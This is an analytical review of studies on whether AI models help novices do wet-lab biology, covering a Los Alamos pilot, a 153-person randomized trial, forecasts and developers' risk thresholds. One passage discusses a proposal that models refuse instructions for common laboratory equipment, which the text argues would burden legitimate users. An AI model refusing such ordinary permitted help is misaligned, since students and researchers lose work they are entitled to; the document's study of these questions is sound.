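Only one published study appears to have given live camera and voice guidance to people who had never done bench work, unlike the junior scientists who trained with LabOS. It was a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to find out whether a larger study would be feasible.

### A camera study that became a text study

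OpenAI (2024) announced the work in July 2024. Experts and novices were to carry out safe, standard laboratory tasks with help from GPT-4o, a model that accepts speech and images as well as text. OpenAI thought the camera could speed up learning, because a novice who didn't recognise the equipment could show it to the model instead of describing it in writing. Axios noted that the company's earlier experiment with GPT-4 had been limited to written tasks and text (*OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, 2024).

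Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. OpenAI supplied the models, and Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget. Unlike the earlier design, the final study had no expert participants, and it compared success rates using a model that people reached only through text. The camera appears only in the paper's account of the preparatory work.

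In that earlier phase, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce video, audio and text. The researchers had thought untrained people might respond better to video and speech than to written instructions, but the volunteers generally found the system distracting and ended up relying on text. Some said the model interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble positioning the camera to get a good view of the bench.

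The model also made mistakes about the equipment, frequently telling people to press a red button on devices that had none. The researchers named this the "red-button problem". A camera should make this mistake less likely, because the model can check its advice against the picture. The researchers don't say whether the devices were in view. If they were, the model was probably relying on a general idea of what laboratory equipment looks like, and the solution would be a better model. Otherwise, the camera's position may have been to blame, and it would need a better mount.

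A missing button is easy to notice, but the advice still caused substantial confusion, perhaps because the volunteers couldn't tell whether the model had the wrong button, device or step. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, argues that a confident error like this can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely. That is plausible, but Romero-Severson and colleagues don't report how much time was lost. They identify ways live guidance can fail, but don't report how many people tried the camera version, how often the error occurred or whether anyone finished the task with it.

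The system may also have performed worse than a finished product would have, because its interface was less refined than those of OpenAI's public products and the volunteers received only general instructions on how to use it.

For the final study, the researchers switched to o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and encouraged people to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length. This seemed to solve the problems. But the switch changed the model, the interface and access to online sources all at once, so the apparent improvement isn't evidence that text is better than video. People also reported that o1's long written answers slowed them down.

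### Ten beginners and a text model

Ten Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience took part in the final study. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. In a harmless three-day exercise, each person separately tried to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up a ring of DNA and make proinsulin, a protein that the body turns into insulin. The researchers supplied all the materials and equipment, and tested the finished samples for proinsulin.

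On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished all three days, compared with one of the five in the control group. Those who had failed could try again. After two attempts, the totals were four of five with o1 and three of five without it. (The text of the paper mentions only one extra success in the control group, but its total and its results for each person show two.)

Participants counted as finishing if they passed a check each day, mainly for whether the bacteria had grown. One person in each group passed every check but produced no detectable proinsulin. If only people with confirmed proinsulin are counted, three succeeded with o1 and two without it.

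Five of the six first-attempt failures happened on the second day, when participants had to grow a new culture and judge when it was ready for the next step. Everyone who got past that day also passed the third. Any advantage from o1 therefore came mostly from one part of the task, and might disappear in a task without a similar obstacle.

### How much ten people can settle

Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce the gap on the first attempt. Suppose that o1 made no difference, so that the same four people would have finished in whichever group they were placed. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, all equally likely to be the ones who finish. In 50 of them, three of the four are in the o1 group, and in another 5, all four are. The chance of a result at least this favourable to o1 is therefore:

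p = (50 + 5) / 210 ≈ 0.26

This version of the test is one-sided, meaning that it counts only results that favour the model. Even so, a gap this large or larger would appear about one time in four if o1 had no effect. The other outcomes are weaker still:

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the first day on the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 |
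| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Produced confirmed protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

With one success in the control group, the first-attempt result would have been statistically significant only if all five people with o1 had finished (p ≈ 0.02). Even if o1 raised the chance of success from 20 to 60 percent, a very large effect, a study with five people in each group would detect it only about 14 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require roughly 20 people in each group.

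Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistically significant results. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, though the results are also consistent with no uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory's own summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), is less careful. It claims that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills, and does not mention the size of the groups or the trouble with the camera.

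The results are also hard to interpret because participants who got stuck could get help from an expert. The expert could help them write another prompt, without revealing the next step, and also gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This let the researchers observe more of the task, but it makes the success rates a poor guide to what a novice could do alone. The help may also have affected the groups differently. Help with a prompt is useful only to someone with a model, and knowing what to ask is part of the skill of using one. On the other hand, expert guidance could have made up for what the control group lacked, hiding some of the uplift.

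### Watching people or counting successes

The researchers concluded that studies like theirs shouldn't aim mainly for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that knowing whether uplift occurred explains little about how it happens. They would rather record which mistakes participants make at each stage, how they use the model and how they react when it is wrong.

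The red button incident supports their case for observation. A table of passes and failures would show that someone failed on the second day, but not that bad advice had confused them. However, observation alone can't show that a model helps. An observer might see o1 help a participant recover from a mistake and never learn that a web page would have done the same. Testing whether the model helps requires a control group and enough participants to make the comparison meaningful despite the variation between people.

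Romero-Severson and colleagues want larger studies and suggest a rule of thumb for their size. If a determined person has only a 1 percent chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest that studies start with at least 100 people using the model, to detect uplift that occurs about 1 percent of the time. The rule equates the chance of giving up with the frequency of uplift, but the two could be very different. Even if they were the same, a study of 100 people would have only a 63 percent chance of seeing a 1-in-100 event (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A 95 percent chance would require about 300 people.

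They also recommend splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the Los Alamos exercise, someone who failed on the second day didn't reach the third on that attempt, so the study produced less evidence about the later steps. With separate segments, every participant would provide evidence on every part of the task.

### Why the researchers still expect vision and voice to matter

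Romero-Severson and colleagues tried live camera and voice guidance but dropped it from the final study because it was distracting and unreliable. They still believe that vision, video and voice "will likely be essential" to the kind of laboratory assistant that would be most useful to people with little skill.

The first conclusion comes from watching volunteers, and the second is a prediction. Both could be true, because some of the faults had little to do with whether a model can coach. A developer can make a model interrupt less or change its voice, and newer camera systems such as LabOS use smart glasses, so users don't have to find a place for the camera. The invented red button is more serious because it concerns the accuracy of the advice. The proteomics assistant, built on a newer model, also reported things that had not happened.

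But the rest of the pilot doesn't support the prediction well. Beginners using text alone finished the exercise, and so did beginners with no model, though some had an expert's help. Vision was therefore not essential for this task. It might be essential for a harder one, in which people fail because of mistakes they can't see or describe, but the pilot didn't include such a task.

The pilot is weak evidence in either direction on the wider question of misuse. The model is now old and the interface was unfinished, so the red button doesn't prove that live coaching fails. The three successes against one aren't evidence for visual coaching either, because those three people had typed their questions.

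### Turning failures into repeatable tests

Bench studies are too slow to repeat for every new model, so Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large studies, perhaps through a consortium, to identify exactly where models help novices and where they fail. Researchers would then recreate those moments in video, audio and text as a benchmark for current and future models.

For example, researchers might show a model a photograph of a laboratory mixer with a dial and a grey switch, and ask how to start it. The model would fail if it mentioned a control that isn't there. Researchers could repeat the test on each new model to see whether the error becomes rarer. To imitate live coaching more closely, they could use a video in which the switch is visible for only two seconds, and ask the question once it is out of view.

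The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test similar in some ways to the pilot. The institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, wrote questions based on problems a novice would face when following a protocol, such as misreading an instrument. Each question combines images with text phrased as a novice would ask for advice. Until 2025, models did much worse than experts, who scored between 42 and 64 percent depending on the task. In mid-2025, models outperformed the experts for the first time. This suggests that the pilot's camera version is a poor indication of how well later models interpret still images, though it doesn't show that those models can guide someone through live work.

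Such tests could detect when a model describes a button that doesn't exist, but not the confusion this causes. A benchmark based on past failures could also miss new ones. For example, a later model that identifies every control correctly would pass a test made from photographs, but it would still be a bad coach if it warned about mistakes too late.

The researchers also suggest, as a safeguard, that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. Their pilot gives some reason to think this would slow novices down, since bad instructions confused them. But students need the same instructions for ordinary coursework, and manuals and videos already cover much of this equipment, so refusing might inconvenience many legitimate users while adding little security.

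### Other small bench studies

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the randomized trial of 153 novices, describes earlier bench studies as rare and either short or very small (ten people or fewer). It cites the Los Alamos pilot and work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight participants followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude.

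When nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, a model has little room to improve the result. Romero-Severson and colleagues say such a task has low "resolution", and thought their own exercise did too. The expert help, however, may have made the exercise look easier than it was. They suggest making tasks harder with time limits or mislabelled samples. This would leave more room for uplift, but the measured effect would depend on which obstacles the researchers chose.

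Anthropic instead concluded from the high success rate that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have suggested. That is reasonable for basic protocols, and the result counts against the view that novices can do almost nothing at a bench without a teacher. It is much weaker evidence about difficult work, as Anthropic recognised. The company later co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the trial of 153 novices.

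The UK AI Security Institute reports more positive results from its internal studies. It says novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. But its report doesn't give the number of participants or any results for a control group, so the first finding doesn't establish uplift. The second doesn't show that interacting with the model caused the success, because more persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work, and people who get further into a task have more to ask about.

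| Study | Participants | Task | Result | Images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, preparatory work | Not reported | Trial runs while designing the study | People found the system distracting and relied on text | Live video and voice |
| Los Alamos, final study | 10 | Three-day exercise with bacteria | On the first attempt, 3 of 5 finished with o1 and 1 of 5 without | None, typed prompts only |
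| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory protocols | No sign of uplift, and everyone did well | Not reported |
| UK AI Security Institute, internal studies | Not reported | "Hard wet lab tasks" | Novices could succeed with a model | Not reported |

No later pilot appears to have compared novices with and without live video guidance. To measure the camera's effect, a study would need three groups: novices with only the internet, novices who also have a text model, and novices who can also show the model their work on camera. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the camera from the effect of having a model.

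Such a study would have to be large, because adding a camera could have a much smaller effect than the model itself. Suppose that 50 percent of novices succeed with a text model and 60 percent succeed when they also have a camera. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each of those two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

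## The randomized trial of 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial comparing novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI models and could send them photographs. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial is the best available evidence on whether models make novices more capable in the laboratory. It provides much weaker evidence about vision, because participants chose whether to send photographs. Measuring the effect of a camera would also require a third group that had models but could not send them photographs.

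### Participants, tasks and tools

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults from the Boston area, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques in the trial. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the model group and 76 to the internet group.

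The trial had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August. Participants worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these represent the kind of work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that participants weren't carrying out a real project. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were the core tasks, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

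Nobody gave participants a protocol or taught them to use the equipment. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and try again if they failed. Unlike the volunteers in the Los Alamos pilot, they couldn't ask an expert for help when they got stuck.

The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The companies' safety classifiers, which block hazardous requests, were turned off. The internet group could use websites, papers and videos, but firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Neither group could email anyone or post on a forum. Before being randomly assigned to a group, all participants spent four hours learning to use AI models, with exercises on vision tools and other features.

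Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't choose one later to suit the results. They mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, and the assessors didn't know which group each sample came from. Participants did know their own group, which could have affected their effort. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended but before anyone matched results to groups, so the change is unlikely to have favoured either group.

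The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, was one of the trial's three funders, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design.

### Results at the bench

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided p-value |
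|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

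The p-value of 0.759 means that if models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to them about three times in four. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead.

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher with models, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7 percent with models and 62.5 percent without (P = 0.025). That result is significant on its own, but the researchers tested four tasks this way without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if models helped with none of the tasks, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19).

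People with models also tended to succeed at cell culture sooner. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet group by day 45. Hong and colleagues report an average difference of about six days. That average includes the waiting time of people who had not yet succeeded, so it reflects the model group's higher success rate as well as its greater speed.

#### Progress short of success

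To measure partial progress, the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group reached each one. The model group was ahead on 21 steps, all but the final step of molecular cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, reports that the model group was ahead on 16 of 17 steps.

Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so a group in which more people start a task will tend to lead at every later step. The counts also depend on where the researchers place the steps. The groups were almost level at the halfway marker the researchers had registered in advance for virus production (13.0 percent with models and 13.2 percent without). A separate statistical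 analysis of how far people got in each task estimated the probability that models helped at between 81 and 96 percent.

Hong and colleagues argue that getting further matters even without final success, because people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks, provided that time and practice are enough to complete the remaining steps.

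#### Why molecular cloning held people back

The models' test scores were most misleading for molecular cloning. By mid-2025, o3 had outscored most of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, but models frequently gave novices the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups submitted correct requests at similar rates. The models could, however, give participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture.

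The cloning results also limit what visual coaching could have achieved in this trial. The main outcome required all three core tasks, and only 15.6 percent of the model group succeeded at cloning, so even perfect coaching on the other two tasks couldn't have raised the main outcome above 15.6 percent. For cloning itself, video of the bench doesn't help a model choose the right piece of DNA from a list.

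#### A few people did most of the succeeding

At least 5.2 percent of the model group and 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded at both cloning and virus production, since those shares completed the core tasks, which required both. If success at one had no connection with success at the other, we would expect about 3 percent and 2 percent. Some people were evidently better than others at this kind of work in general. Reasoning ability may be one reason. Each standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above the average on a test of non-verbal reasoning went with nearly double the odds of success at cell culture. Prior biology experience made no visible difference, though nobody in the trial had much of it.

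Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to tell whether models help the most capable novices more or less than everyone else. This matters for biosecurity because the people most likely to succeed at a dangerous project are probably more capable than average.

### What the trial could and couldn't detect

The tasks turned out to be much harder than the researchers had expected when they decided how many people to recruit.

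| Outcome | Expected, internet only | Expected, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had expected the models to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the results were the reverse. They had thought cell culture would be hard for novices because it relies on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group, which worked without models, succeeded at the task without a mentor. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate in their discussion as much higher than anticipated, although it was close to the planning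 figure.

Low success rates also reduced the trial's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on the core tasks. Starting from the internet group's success rate of 6.6 percent, doubling the odds gives:

odds = 0.066 / 0.934 ≈ 0.070

new success rate = 0.141 / 1.141 ≈ 12.3%

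If models had nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to 12.3 percent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect almost two times in three. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require more than 300 people in each group. The trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting a larger increase, to a success rate of about 17 percent (an odds ratio of 3).

The main result is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, in which 40 percent of people with models would succeed, but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate, a change that a biosecurity specialist would want to know about.

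#### Combining the tasks

Because the separate results were so uncertain, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that a novice with AI models is 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task of this kind as a novice without them. The 95 percent credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true ratio lies in that range.

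If 20 of 100 novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI models. The interval runs from 15 to 52, so the models could slightly reduce the number of successes or more than double it. The estimated probability of some benefit is about 85 percent.

The same analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, although the model group did slightly worse on them, with four successes against five. The estimate is above 1 because the analysis also uses the other results. If models helped with cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification, it treats the low count on the core tasks as partly bad luck. This is sensible with so few successes, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about another. Cloning may be an exception, since models failed there for an identifiable reason.

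Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered beforehand. A modest average benefit still seems the most likely explanation of the overall results. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the 1.4-fold figure as an improvement in step-by-step advancement, but the figure refers to success at a whole task.

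### Photographs sent to the models

About 60 percent of the model group uploaded at least one image for a model to analyse. The rest had smartphones from the study and had just practised with vision tools, so lack of access can't explain why they didn't. But the practice used generic examples, so they may not have thought to show a model their own cells or an unfamiliar machine.

The true share of non-users could be below 40 percent. Hong and colleagues counted images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, whose data didn't include file exports, so anyone who sent photographs only to Claude would be counted as a non-user. Claude generated about a quarter of the models' text in the trial. The images counted could also include screenshots as well as photographs of the bench.

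Among people with models, the number of images they uploaded didn't predict success at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95 per standard deviation in uploads (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). For someone with the group's average success rate of 69 percent, uploading one standard deviation more images would correspond to a rate of 68 percent, with an interval from 57 to 77 percent. The data are therefore compatible with a sizeable increase or a sizeable decrease in success from uploading more images.

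#### Why a lack of correlation proves little

Participants chose whether to upload images, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Someone whose work is going badly has more reason to send a photograph and ask what went wrong.

An invented example shows how this could hide a real benefit. Suppose 100 beginners try to make a dilution series with food colouring. Without photographs, the 50 careful beginners would each have an 80 percent chance of success, and the 50 struggling ones would each have a 40 percent chance. Sending photographs raises anyone's chance by 10 percentage points. Ten careful beginners and 40 struggling ones send them.

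| | Number of people | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent photographs | 10 careful, 40 struggling | 9 + 20 = 29 | 58% |
| Sent none | 40 careful, 10 struggling | 32 + 4 = 36 | 72% |

Photographs helped everyone who used them, yet those people did worse as a group than those who used none. The bias could also go the other way. If the most motivated participants had sent the most photographs, uploading could have looked useful even if the models' replies did not help.

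Comparing the whole groups avoids this problem, because access to models was assigned at random. But that comparison measures the effect of everything the models offer, including text, images and document analysis. Photographs could account for anywhere from none to all of the 13.6-point gap in cell culture, and the trial can't show how much. If they accounted for all of it, the benefit to the 60 percent who uploaded any would average about 23 points.

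Researchers could learn more from a similar trial if they randomly chose half of the participants with access to models and asked them to photograph their work at fixed points. Some of that half would forget, and some of the other half would send photographs anyway, but any difference in results between the halves would be due to the request rather than to how well the work was going.

#### Still pictures and live coaching

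Even a clear result about uploads would have been only indirect evidence about visual coaching. Participants who send a photograph have already decided to ask about something, so uploads don't test whether a model monitoring the work through a camera would catch errors that novices miss.

Cell culture was a reasonable task on which to look for an effect of images, since it involves judging cells by eye. The researchers analysed only this task because too few people succeeded at most of the others. The result therefore doesn't apply to tasks such as virus production, where photographs might have been more or less useful.

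### Why both groups preferred YouTube

In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey some of the tacit knowledge of laboratory work better than text does. They add that interfaces such as augmented reality might make models more useful to novices, and cite LabOS and the proteomics assistant as examples, but they didn't test such an interface.

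YouTube's lead over any single model may reflect split votes, because participants with models could choose among products from three companies, while YouTube had no close rival as a video site. These participants also used models more than any single internet resource. The survey shows that participants valued video highly, but not that video helped them more than models did.

Weak evidence suggests that video did help. Across both groups, people who searched YouTube more tended to do better at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.45 per standard deviation (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 2.18). The association appeared mostly in the internet group, perhaps because models can partly replace instructional videos, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The searches also have the same problem as the uploads, because participants chose how many to make.

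The preference for YouTube may mean that novices learn best by watching, in which case a model that demonstrates a technique or comments on their own work might help them more than typed instructions. But both groups already had video demonstrations, so a visual coach would provide uplift only if it offered something the videos did not.

### Poor benchmarks or poor use of the models?

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true, for why models did so well on written tests but helped so little in the laboratory. Benchmarks may overstate how useful models are to novices, in which case a higher score on the next one is little reason for concern. Or these novices may have used the models badly, and uplift could grow as people gain practice, even if the models don't improve.

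Participants' opinions changed in a way that fits the first explanation, which rests on the difference between an expert's question and a novice's. Between weeks 2 and 8, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to difficult tasks. But opinions are a poor measure of benefit, since the model group lost confidence in the models even as it did better at cell culture.

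The second explanation fits the very uneven use of the models. Some people generated almost no text with them over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens. Four hours of training may not have been enough, and 40 percent apparently never tried images. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, cites this lack of images as a sign that participants may not have made the best use of the models. It says more data is needed to know whether images help.

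The data on how much people used the models are no more decisive than the data on images. Hong and colleagues point out that heavier users did no better at cell culture, which seems to count against the second explanation, but the estimate slightly favoured heavier users (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). People who were struggling may also have asked more questions. A better test would give longer training to a random half of the people with models.

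#### Wrong advice from the models

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. They conclude that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. They also report that the accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026, and give the example of a cloning problem that an older model gets wrong and a newer one gets right.

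Cell culture, which depends heavily on physical skill, produced the clearest gain in the trial. Choosing the right DNA and materials for molecular cloning is a cognitive task, and it was one of the things the models did worst. These results complicate a common interpretation of the trial, that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. *From Protocol to Pipette* draws this conclusion from a useful comparison with the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with models did far better on written problems.

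Because advice has improved, the trial's figure of 1.42 should also not be treated as an estimate for current models. A novice with a 2026 model might get through the part of cloning where people failed in 2025. But Rodriguez and colleagues analysed existing conversations, not new laboratory work, so they did not test whether better advice makes novices more successful. Their findings also have little to do with vision, so if the next trial finds greater uplift, much of it could come from better answers to typed questions.

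#### Differences from a real attempt

The trial differed from a real attempt at misuse in ways that bias the estimate in both directions. Participants got a working laboratory and most of the materials they needed, while someone acting alone would have to obtain both. The researchers also simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But a determined person could take longer than 156 hours, ask strangers for help online and get plenty of practice with the models.

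Some of these restrictions had a good reason. If participants had been allowed to ask human experts, differences between those experts could have obscured the models' effect. Switching off the safety classifiers let the researchers measure what the models could do without them, though the public versions might have helped less. METR argues in its essay that a trial like this may underestimate real-world capability, and that policymakers should consider its results alongside other evidence.

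The trial also didn't cover a possibility that *From Protocol to Pipette* raises, in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and leaves the bench work to trained staff or laboratory robots.

### Forecasts before and after the results

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks.

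| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do and greatly overestimated how much the models would help them. Virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work was when they were learning it. But they expected a smaller relative benefit from the models than other forecasters did. These comparisons between groups are tentative because the groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant.

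In mid-2025, experts predicted that the models would more than double the success rate, so the trial's weaker result was new information. But the trial had low power, and a true doubling could still have produced a result like this one.

Forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but their figures show that only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

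A larger effect in a future trial would have changed the forecasters' views more. When asked to imagine that 25 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without, they gave a median estimate of 0.7 percent for the probability of the outbreak. These estimates are opinions about risk, but they indicate how much uplift at the bench would worry the forecasters.

### Prospects for another trial

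No later randomized trial of bench work appears to have reported results with 2026 models or live video. Active Site says it intends to repeat the study as models change. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected 7 percent of participants with access to models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and expected that share to rise to 11 percent by 2030.

A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to confirm even the 2030 forecast. The first trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and an increase to 11 percent would be a smaller effect than that if the internet group's success rate stayed near 6.6 percent. Easier tasks, more participants, or registering progress through the steps in advance as a main outcome would improve the chance of detecting an effect.

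According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and kept a team of four busy for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to assess new models in between. It sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, because most costs are fixed and giving participants another model is easy once they are in the laboratory.

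## How developers and government institutes assess and limit the risk

A bench trial takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker tests to decide how to release a model. They compare the results with thresholds they chose beforehand, and describe the tests and the model's safeguards in a system card.

### Thresholds for novices and experts

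OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model as "High" for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without a person.

Anthropic similarly sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities with which a model could lead to severe harm without preventive measures.

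Developers have applied the lower thresholds as a precaution. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant level, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, as High in July 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI still calls its High rating precautionary and says that further studies of novices in the laboratory might change it.

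The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind such precautions an "evidence dilemma", because models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. For example, the models used in the trial of 153 novices were already out of date when the results appeared.

Visual coaching of novices matters mainly for the lower thresholds. The leading models have already crossed these for other reasons, so showing that one of them coaches well through a camera would not change its rating. Developers therefore have little reason to measure coaching when they rate models. They could have more reason at the higher threshold, because experts at an OpenAI workshop on Critical risks named laboratory assistance as one of the main bottlenecks.

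### What the newest system cards test

OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It tests its models on this with four sets of written questions and compares their scores with those of human experts. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, passed three of the four thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
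|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra refuses some of the questions, so its raw score understates its knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra exceeds the threshold only with this adjustment.

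A later release shows how much adjusting for refusals can matter. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a model released on 30 October for approved life-science organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as Astra but refuses less. On what appears to be the same test, it refused 9.4 percent of questions, compared with Astra's 29.2 percent. It scored 78.3 percent if refusals count as wrong and 85.0 percent if they count as correct. Both models' underlying ability is therefore probably between these figures, which lie on either side of the 80 percent threshold, and Astra's adjusted score of 90 percent was a cautious overestimate.

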